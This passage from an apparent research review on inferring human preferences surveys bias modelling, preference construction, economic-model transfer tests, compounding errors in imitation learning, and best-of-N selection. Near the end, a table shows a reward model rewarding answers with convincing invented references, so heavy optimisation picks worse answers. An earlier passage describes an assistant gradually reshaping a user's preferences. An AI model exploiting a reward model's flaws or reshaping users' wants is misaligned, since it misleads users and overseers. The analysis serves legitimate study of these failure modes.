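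This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor can ruin the inference, because the designer has to infer something different in each case. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and the reward in their experiments has a single unknown number. There is no V to add, so the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate use cannot arise. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique best reward, and that two rewards can have similar numbers but call for very different behaviour. Hong and colleagues accept that some environments would greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

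A designer can therefore make the inference more stable by allowing only a few possible rewards, but this raises the risk that the true reward is not among them. In the running example, the designer considered only A and B, so the inference was stable and very confident, but it would be wrong if C were true.

### Learning people's biases from data

If a designer assumes the wrong bias when modelling a person, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) credit this warning to Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, and illustrate it with an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A designer who instead assumes that the student is impulsive might infer that they enjoy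 writing late at night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, they had to make assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the designer knows what the person wants in some of those tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

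The researchers tested this in random 14 × 14 mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator included optimal, short-sighted, impulsive, overconfident and underconfident ones, with and without random errors. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. A neural network served as the planner, and the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards until the two together reproduced the demonstrations.

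The table averages results over the 12 demonstrators. The middle column shows the true reward a system earned by optimising the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows how often the network and the inferred reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions after the researchers moved the walls.

| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 58.8% |
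| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learn bias and reward together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learn bias and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% | 69.1% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. The method in the last row predicted people's actions best but was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. It earned the same 2.6% for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with the demonstrators' aims. Mindermann and Armstrong described this problem, and here it appeared in an ordinary training run. A designer who chose between these methods by testing their predictions on new mazes would have picked the worst one.

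Using a neural network as the planner also reduced performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, a system with an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the method that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss may now be much smaller. But a better network would not remove the need for the assumptions, since the method with the 2.6% score already predicted actions best.

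Assuming that people are close to optimal can mislead a designer. Under C, the user gets what they want on hard questions 80% of the time, compared with only 20% under B, because under B they cannot check. A designer who treats every wrong pick as a departure from good planning would therefore favour C. To assess B fairly, the designer has to judge the user's choices by what the user could know at the time.

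### When mistakes are informative

People's mistakes can also help the designer, because how often someone chooses against a preference can show how strong it is. Suppose two people both prefer tea to coffee, one slightly and one strongly. If they never make mistakes, both always pick tea, and the designer can't tell from their choices whose preference is stronger. If they follow the Bradley–Terry rule with score differences of 1 and 5, the first picks tea about 73% of the time and the second about 99%.

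Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people in 20 random environments, using eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The designer knew exactly how each person was irrational. With enough data and the right strength of irrationality, every kind except one could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses, based on prospect theory.

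They found a similar effect in a driving simulator. The driver planned a fixed number of steps ahead and had one of four rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Identifying one of four equally likely rewards takes 2 bits of information.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 50% |
| 5 | 0.81 bits | 44% |
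| 7 | 0.01 bits | 25% |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way whatever the reward, so the designer learned almost nothing about the reward. A more short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which showed the designer that the driver valued speed.

The same thing can happen in the running example. If B is true and the user had been able to check everything from the start, they would have picked correct answers most of the time, and their choices would have revealed little about whether they like short answers. Their actual choices on hard questions show that they like short answers when they cannot tell which one is correct. Knowing this could help the assistant choose between two correct answers of different lengths.

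All of this depends on the designer having the right model. When Chan and colleagues wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model for a person with a systematic bias, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they had not noticed a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this looks like evidence that the rewards are nearly equal.

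The model did not have to be perfect, though. In many cases, a designer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These are averages from small simulations, so they don't contradict Skalse and Abate's worst cases. They suggest that a rough model of a known bias is usually worth having, although Chan and colleagues say that a designer needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

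### Preferences that do not exist yet

Everything so far has assumed that the person wants something definite and that the designer only has to discover it. Some of the evidence that Mindermann and Armstrong cite makes this doubtful. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. In another, the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. It is hard to believe that these people had a fixed price or a settled opinion that the researchers merely measured badly.

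If people form some preferences only when someone asks, there may be no fact about whether B or C is true. The user may never have thought about whether a long, correct answer to a hard question is worth reading. They may decide when they first use the checking tool, and how the tool presents the answers could affect their decision.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. Suppose a user prefers long answers in eight comparisons out of ten. After six months with an assistant that gives only short answers, they prefer short ones in eight out of ten. The assistant's answers now match 80% of the user's choices, just as they would if it had adapted to someone who had always liked short answers. Satisfying expressed preferences therefore does not show that a system respects what people want, because the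 system may have changed what they want. The paper also points out that people have preferences at several levels, such as wanting a quick answer now and wanting to understand the subject eventually, and that it is unclear which should take priority.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues more broadly that preferences should not be the starting point, whether as an account of what people value, as evidence about it or as the standard for how a system should behave. Much of the field assumes that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible, and with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences. But some preferences are antisocial, and a system that satisfied a user's wish to humiliate a colleague, for example, would not be well aligned.

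Combining preferences causes trouble too. Suppose that three users rank three styles of answer as follows:

| User | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal | Friendly | Terse |
| 2 | Friendly | Terse | Formal |
| 3 | Terse | Formal | Friendly |

Two of the three users prefer formal to friendly, two prefer friendly to terse, and two prefer terse to formal. Each user has a clear ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three styles the same score, so it predicts that people are indifferent even though every user has a strong opinion.

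Direct fitting avoids only some of these objections. A designer who fits a policy to behaviour need not make any claim about what people value, so the policy cannot contain a false theory about why the student stayed up late. Behavioural cloning can also copy people who follow a professional standard, such as careful editors, without treating the standard as a personal preference.

But direct fitting still targets people's choices. If the order of the answers affects which one people pick, the policy will reflect that effect. DPO would also treat the three styles as equally good. And a policy fitted to the user's latest choices would keep giving short answers, whether the user had always liked them or had only got used to them.

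A full human model can at least represent these possibilities separately. It could include the effect of answer order, or of six months with the assistant, and predict what the user would choose without that effect. The designer would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later preference should count, and couldn't do so from choice data alone. A designer who fits a policy directly makes the same decision by choosing which months of data to use.

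## Which approach predicts choices in new situations?

Experiments are a better guide to what usually happens than theorems about reusing a reward in a new environment, which mostly concern the worst case. Researchers can fit an explicit theory of choice and a flexible algorithm to the same data, then compare how well they predict choices outside that data. Economists and psychologists have run most of these tests, usually on choices about money.

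### Valuing lotteries

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. The task was to predict a person's certainty equivalent for a lottery, which is the sure sum they value as much as the lottery. Someone who values a 50% chance of $10 the same as a certain $3 has a certainty equivalent of $3. The data came from 44 groups of people, or subject pools, in 14 published papers. Each pool contributed between 72 and 8,906 answers, and 30 of the pools came from a single study that compared countries.

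They compared two theories with two flexible algorithms. Expected utility theory assumes that people attach a utility to each prize and average the utilities using the true probabilities. The version in this test has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, because it also lets people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its value is

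w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂),

where v turns money into value and w turns the true probability into the weight that the person gives it. The theory predicts whichever sure sum has the same value. The algorithms were a random forest and kernel regression, which relies most on the answers to similar lotteries. Neither contains any theory of how people treat risk.

Andrews and colleagues first trained and tested each method within the same pool. Both algorithms had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the differences were small. Compared with the random forest's error, prospect theory's averaged 1.06 times as large and expected utility theory's averaged 1.21 times as large.

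They then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another. Because some pools are harder to predict than others, they scored each method by its normalized transfer error, which is

(error in the new pool after training on the old one) / (lowest error of any method fitted to the new pool itself).

A score of 1 means the method lost nothing by learning from other people, and a score of 2 means its error was twice the best achievable. Across all pairs of pools, scores from the 5th to the 95th percentile ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. If a new pool comes from the same source as the other 44, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the method's score on the new pool.

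The two ranges start at the same point, so the random forest often transferred well, but it occasionally made very large errors. In a direct comparison, its error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower.

Ordinary tuning would not have prevented this. When Andrews and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings by testing on held-out answers from the training pool, the algorithms transferred worse than with the default settings.

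### New people or new problems

Two pools can differ because people value the same lotteries differently, or because researchers asked them about different lotteries. The 30 pools from the country comparison differ almost only in the first way. In 29 of them, people valued the same 27 lotteries, and in the other they valued 23 of those. Among these pools, the methods had indistinguishable ranges of transfer error. The methods still differed somewhat once the errors were normalized, but prospect theory and the random forest were closer to each other than in the full data.

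So the theories had almost no advantage when only the people changed. Their advantage came from predicting answers about lotteries unlike those in the training data. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary pools:

| Pool | Lottery | People's answer | Decision tree | Expected utility theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 50% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $3 | $3 | $3 |
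| 2 | The same | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | $3 | Just under $11 |

In the second pool, both methods are wrong by $1. In the third, the decision tree still predicts $3, although the lottery never pays less than $10. With expected utility theory, we can work out the third answer from the first. If z dollars have a utility of z^a, the first answer implies that 0.5 × 10^a = 3^a, so a is about 0.58. The new lottery then has a utility of 0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58, the same as receiving a little under $11 for certain.

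The real data show the same pattern. In three pools, researchers varied the probabilities but kept the prizes fixed. When the methods were trained on one of these pools, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when they were trained on any other pool. Training on three pools at once also narrowed the gap. So a designer who can collect varied data needs a theory less.

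The theories transferred better to new lotteries because they had a roughly correct account of how a person's answer to one lottery relates to their answer to another. Flexibility alone does not explain the difference. A flexible algorithm can pick up quirks of one group, such as a liking for certain digits, that do not carry over to the next, but then it should also have transferred worse when the lotteries stayed the same. Prospect theory is not very rigid here either. The economist Liang describes a measure of how much a theory rules out, on which 0 means that it can fit any pattern and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes.

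By the same reasoning, an explicit model of people may add little when an assistant moves to new users who ask familiar kinds of questions. It could help more when users face a kind of choice that was missing from the data, provided that the model correctly links the old choices to the new ones. The 20 comparisons in the running example were not enough to determine whether hypothesis B or C makes that link correctly.

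These tests also score how well a model predicts people's answers, which may not reflect what is good for them. Suppose someone values a 1% chance of $1,000 at $50, five times its average payout. Prospect theory can fit this by giving the 1% chance a weight of 5%. It predicts the same answer whether the extra weight is a mistake or part of what the person wants, such as the pleasure of hoping, so an assistant advising them still has to decide whether to correct it.

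### A theory that failed in new games

Explicit theories can also predict poorly when the problems change. Liang describes an experiment by Fudenberg and Liang (2019) on games in which two players choose their actions at the same time. The simple Level-1 model assumes that each player expects the other to choose at random and picks the best response to random play. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would predict badly, used it to generate new ones, and had people play them. The model predicted play in these games poorly, even though people's choices followed consistent patterns.

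Fudenberg and Liang also looked at games in which a machine learning algorithm was right and the Level-1 model was wrong. In those games, people chose as if they disliked risk. When Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the model, it predicted the existing data as well as the algorithm did. It also predicted play well in other games, including some that a different team analysed later. An advantage of an explicit theory is that when it fails, researchers can see which assumption to change, though they may need a flexible algorithm to notice the failure.

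### Paying families to send children to school

In economics, a structural model derives people's choices from what they want and the limits they face. Liang cites a study of cash payments as evidence that structural models give better policy recommendations in new settings than flexible algorithms do, but the study's findings are more mixed.

In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (2018), Gechter, Samii and colleagues imagine a planner in Morocco who must decide which children to offer a monthly payment for attending school. The planner has the full results of an earlier experiment in Mexico and data on Moroccan children who were not offered payments. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the children, then scored each choice using a randomised experiment run in Morocco. They subtracted the cost of the payments, so money for a child who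 would have gone to school anyway counted as a loss.

A structural model can predict the effect of a payment that nobody in the data has received. Suppose a family has an income of 100, and the child could earn 40 by working. If the family is offered 10 for sending the child to school, it has 110 if the child attends and 140 if the child works. A family with an income of 110 whose child could earn 30 faces the same choice without any payment. In general, a payment of g acts like raising the family's income by g and lowering the child's wage by g. A planner can predict how the first family would respond from what families like the second already do, but only if the two kinds of family would value school equally in the same position.

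| Method | Main data | Outcome in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect for each age and sex | Mexican experiment | Joint best; offered payments to 13% of children |
| Random forest with many family traits | Mexican experiment | Worse than the age-and-sex table; offered too many payments |
| Flexible structural model | Moroccan families without payments | Slightly better than paying for every child |
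| Structural model with fixed formulas, looking years ahead | Moroccan families without payments | Joint best; offered payments to almost nobody |

The best structural model did no better than a table of averages by age and sex. It recommended almost no payments, and any method that did this would have scored well because, by the study's standard, the payments were barely worth their cost for any child.

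The comparison also mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the data, because the structural models were trained on Moroccan families and the other methods on Mexican ones. A clearer pattern is that the simpler, less flexible method did better with either source of data. Gechter and colleagues think the random forest picked up quirks of the Mexican programme, while the flexible structural model gave volatile estimates. They call the results preliminary because they had data on seven programmes but compared only one pair of countries.

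The evidence for structural models is somewhat better within Mexico. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) reports that a model by Todd and Wolpin very closely predicted the school attendance rates of different groups of children it had not been fitted to.

### More data on more kinds of choice

Theories do less well against machine learning when researchers have a lot of data on the task. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, studied choices between pairs of gambles. According to Liang, existing theories fall far short of machine learning on this task. Their formulas are part of the problem. When Peterson and colleagues kept the structure of prospect theory but let a neural network learn the curves for money and probability, the resulting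 model predicted choices better than the usual versions of the theory. It was also slightly more accurate than a version of expected utility theory with a learned curve.

These were ordinary held-out tests, in which the new gambles resembled the old ones, so the results do not contradict Andrews and colleagues. Liang adds that theories predict almost as well as machine learning on some tasks, such as valuing lotteries with known odds, but much worse on others, such as valuing lotteries with unknown odds. It is an open question whether the two groups of tasks differ in any systematic way.

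Direct fitting could still handle new situations if the training data covered enough different ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested this idea with Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

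The table shows the typical probability each model assigned to the choice a person made, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report. The cognitive models are established psychological theories of each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
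| Choice among three options with unknown payoffs | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

In the second test, a task about spaceships searching for treasure became one about magic carpets. In the third, the cognitive model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing that carried over. The training data contained no logical reasoning, and no cognitive model could make a meaningful prediction for those tasks, whereas Centaur can at least attempt any experiment described in words. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. A smaller version of Centaur, with 8 billion parameters, did less well on unfamiliar experiments.

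This is the best evidence that direct fitting can generalize to new tasks, but Centaur had several advantages in the comparison. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adjust to each person based on their earlier choices. For the three-option test, the cognitive model's parameters came from one two-option experiment. Centaur had trained on experiments with two options and on others with more than three, so a three-option task was only a small change from its training. Centaur also started with whatever Llama had learned about people from text.

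An explicit theory can sometimes be revised until it fits people's choices as well as a model trained directly on them. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to explain the choices, turned its explanation into a formula, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. People sometimes picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. After the researchers changed the formula to allow for this, it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could still read it.

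### What Centaur relies on

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without using much information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices. If people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, for example, a model using only that pattern would give their actual choices a typical probability of 61%, which is higher than the cognitive models' average of 57% in the table. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models without the history of choices.

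Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

- **No instructions.** They kept the record of what happened in each round but deleted the explanation of the task. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the explanation with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four.
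- **Choices only.** They deleted everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The test with misleading instructions is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict people. The person in the record was plainly not answering "J" every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction too. The test with only the choices is more convincing, because Centaur had nothing left from which to work out the task. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it does use some information about the task.

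Relying on past choices is a sensible way to predict the next choice in a familiar situation, but a poor way to predict how people will respond to a change, such as the new checking tool in the running example.

Other critics gave Centaur tasks on which people have well-known limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour because nothing in the system corresponds to the basic limits of human thinking.

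*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. Like the network that started from BEAST, Centaur gives a single prediction without separating what the person wanted from where they went wrong.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model, Chiron, to represent psychological constructs (the underlying traits and attitudes that psychologists measure), predict what individuals do, and match how answers are distributed across a population. Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose language models. When it simulated social science experiments, its errors in effect sizes were 82% to 94% lower.

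Chiron is closer than Centaur to an explicit model of people. However, comparing Chiron with general-purpose models cannot separate the benefit of representing constructs from the benefit of training on human behaviour. Separating them would require a second copy of Chiron, trained on the same behaviour without the constructs.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure how much information about people a language model contains before anyone trains it on a particular task. They define this as the number of examples a flexible algorithm would need to predict equally well. If a random forest needed 500 people's records to match the language model, for instance, the measure would be 500. In a long-running survey of American households, they found that the number was large for some economic variables and much smaller for others. So a designer cannot assume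 that a language model's general information about people will make up for missing data in a new setting.

A theory can also supply some of the missing knowledge, as BEAST did for choices between gambles. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the same method to the prices of financial options. Combining an economic model with a network did substantially better there than using the economic model alone or training a network only on real data.

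### Misleading cues

Research on classifiers offers a different reason to model more than the label. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Li, Kumar and Pathak studied cues that predict the label in the training data but fail later. In the standard Waterbirds test, 95% of the water birds in the training pictures appear in front of water, and 95% of the land birds appear in front of land. A classifier can do well on these pictures by using only the background, but then misclassify a land bird in front of a lake.

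Suppose water in the background favours "water bird" by 19 to 1, while the bird's shape favours "land bird" by 99 to 1. If the two clues are independent and both kinds of bird are equally common, the combined odds are 99 to 19 for "land bird", a probability of 84%. A classifier that uses only the background gives "land bird", the right answer, a probability of 5%.

An ideal discriminative classifier would also combine both clues. In practice, a discriminative classifier may learn to use the background and memorise the few exceptions. It then makes almost no errors in training, so further training teaches it little about shape. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, so it learns about the bird as well. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers matched or beat the best existing methods on five standard tests with images and text, but that their advantage depends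 on properties of the data.

People's judgements of chatbots contain similar cues. If the better answers in a set of comparisons are usually longer, a reward model may learn to score length. But this result does not favour two-stage RLHF over DPO, because both fit preferences discriminatively. Both kinds of model that Razin and colleagues compared were also fitted this way. The separate reward models generalised better to paraphrases, but not from chat to maths.

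The labels in these tests were also correct, since the background of an image doesn't change whether the bird in it is a land bird. A user's choices, however, can be mistakes. To identify them, the designer needs a model of the user, because a fuller model of the chatbot's answers would not reveal which choices were mistaken.

### Changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning when the rules of a task change. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It learned with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

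Starting from the same model, the researchers either continued supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions or used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows accuracy under the new rules on the text versions of the tasks.

| Task | Before this training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

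Imitation made the model worse at both tasks under the new rules, and reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened when the model had to read the cards or the streets from images. Reinforcement learning still needed some imitation first, because the original model did not follow instructions reliably enough to learn from rewards.

This result is only indirect evidence about learning what people want. The reward came from a program that checked each answer, so it always matched the goal, whereas a reward model fitted to people's choices can misrepresent it. The goal also stayed the same when the rules changed, and the prompt stated the new rules. A user who gets a checking tool may not mention it, and the assistant would then have to work out that something had changed.

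## How errors grow once the system acts

Researchers chose the situations in the tests of prediction, but a system that acts also affects which situations it faces. Its own actions can therefore take it outside its training data. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb sees the road from an angle that never appeared in the demonstrations. Similarly, a chatbot trained to score well on a reward model begins to write answers unlike any that people compared. The driver drifts by accident, whereas the chatbot's training pushes it towards whatever answers score highest, including ones that nobody has judged.

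### One mistake leads to another

Suppose that a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the calculation for a task of T steps. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the policy must get t − 1 steps right before it errs. It then loses T − t + 1 steps, counting the mistake itself. The expected number of lost steps is therefore the sum, over t from 1 to T, of

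ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1).

When mistakes are rare, this comes to about εT²/2. The policy has a chance of about εT of going wrong somewhere, and going wrong costs it half the task on average. With ε at 0.1%, the losses are as follows:

| Steps in the task | Steps lost if the policy recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

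Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. On a task of 1,000 steps, a policy that is 99.9% accurate in familiar situations can lose more than a third of those steps.

Ross and Bagnell prove the general bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). If each step costs at most 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². This is twice the figure above because ε is an average over the task, and the mistakes may all come at the start. With 100 steps, a policy could have a 10% chance of going wrong at the first step and no chance afterwards. Its error rate still averages 0.1%, but it loses 10 steps on average.

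Mistakes do less damage in many tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider tasks where an expert could take over after any mistake and recover at an extra cost of at most u. Over T steps, the policy's extra cost is then at most uTε, which is half a step if u is 5, T is 100 and ε is 0.001. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which the original demonstrations may not include.

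Their method, DAgger, collects the missing data. The designer runs the policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. But DAgger needs an expert who will keep answering questions, and its guarantee is weak when one mistake can ruin the whole task, because u is then about as large as T.

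### When cloning avoids the growth

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) ask how low the error will be after training on n complete demonstrations. Cloning usually minimises the log loss. Added up over a demonstration, this loss measures how improbable the whole sequence of actions is under the policy. Foster and colleagues prove that minimising this loss limits the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the sequence.

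This is enough to avoid compounding. Until the first departure, the policy and the demonstrator are in the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. A departure can cost at most R, the largest possible total reward. If the designer has k candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ the policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most

8R × log(2k/δ) / n.

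With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, that is 8.5% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The result depends on three conditions:

- One of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.
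- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. Otherwise the number of candidates grows rapidly with T.

People often do not meet the second condition. When a demonstrator's actions vary and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, even an expert who answers questions during training cannot improve on these guarantees.

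In the paper's experiments, policies learned to imitate an expert in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider. The gap between the policies' performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. Results for generating text were similar but less clear. Error growth with the square of the task's length (T²) is therefore a danger, but it does not mean that every long imitation will fail.

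### When the learner cannot match the demonstrator

The first condition fails whenever the learner is less capable than the demonstrator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can then grow with length again, even with unlimited data. They measure the distance between the sequences that the policy and the demonstrator produce. If the best available policy is at a distance of 0.001, ordinary cloning can settle on one whose distance is on the order of 0.001 times the sequence length, or 0.5 for a 500-word text, ignoring constants. Cloning can also fail completely, because the log loss is infinite for any policy that gives a recorded action zero probability, however good that policy is otherwise.

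Rohatgi and colleagues propose a smoothed version of the loss that keeps the growth roughly proportional to T. They prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can do better. A different kind of estimator avoids the growth entirely but takes too much computation to be practical. These results also apply to language models, because training a model to predict the next word is a form of behavioural cloning.

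Robots have a further problem because their actions are continuous. A policy can only approximately match the angle at which a person holds a steering wheel, whereas it can choose exactly the same word as a person. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with T. An error that grows by 10% a step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance would die away if the policy did nothing.

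The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Actions that keep one stable make the other unstable, so any policy that imitates the expert well risks using the wrong actions for the system it is in. In a simulation based on this idea, doing nothing caused larger errors than cloning at first, but those errors did not build up, and doing nothing eventually performed better than every learned policy.

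The result covers smooth, deterministic policies, however the designer trains them. Learning a reward from the demonstrations does not help unless the system can also practise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies did better, including those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). Cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both action chunking and varied demonstrations.

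*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach that relies on practice. Its example is a self-driving car that cannot recognise the hand gestures human drivers respond to at junctions. The car is bound to make some mistakes, and the demonstrations alone do not show which ones are serious. It has to find out by acting, for instance in a simulator.

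Their method, a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, repeatedly looks for a reward that scores the demonstrator's behaviour above the policy's, then trains the policy to earn more of that reward. To save time, the policy starts practising from situations in the demonstrations. They prove that this avoids quadratic growth in errors if the available policies can make nearly the best possible improvements in those situations, whatever the reward. They also find that practice should include situations the learner can reach by itself, because practising only the second half of a backflip is of little use to a robot that can never complete the first half.

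An explicit reward has a clear advantage here because it lets the system weigh one mistake against another. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) combines a learned reward with a learned model of the environment, so that a robot can search for a way to recover while acting. But cloning remains competitive when the data are good. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that policies learned from human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods they were compared with could not. It recommends checking the data, the training choices and the conditions of use before blaming imitation itself.

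### Picking the best of N answers

A learned reward causes a different problem. Suppose a chatbot writes N answers and gives the user the one its reward model scores highest. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with the same distribution. On average, an answer's true quality is then half its score. The chosen answer is therefore worse than its score suggests, but a larger N still gives better answers.

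Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a convincing but invented reference. The reward model gives every such answer a score of 10, though the answer's true quality is −3.

| Answers (N) | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's quality, random errors only | Winner's quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
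| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −3.0 |

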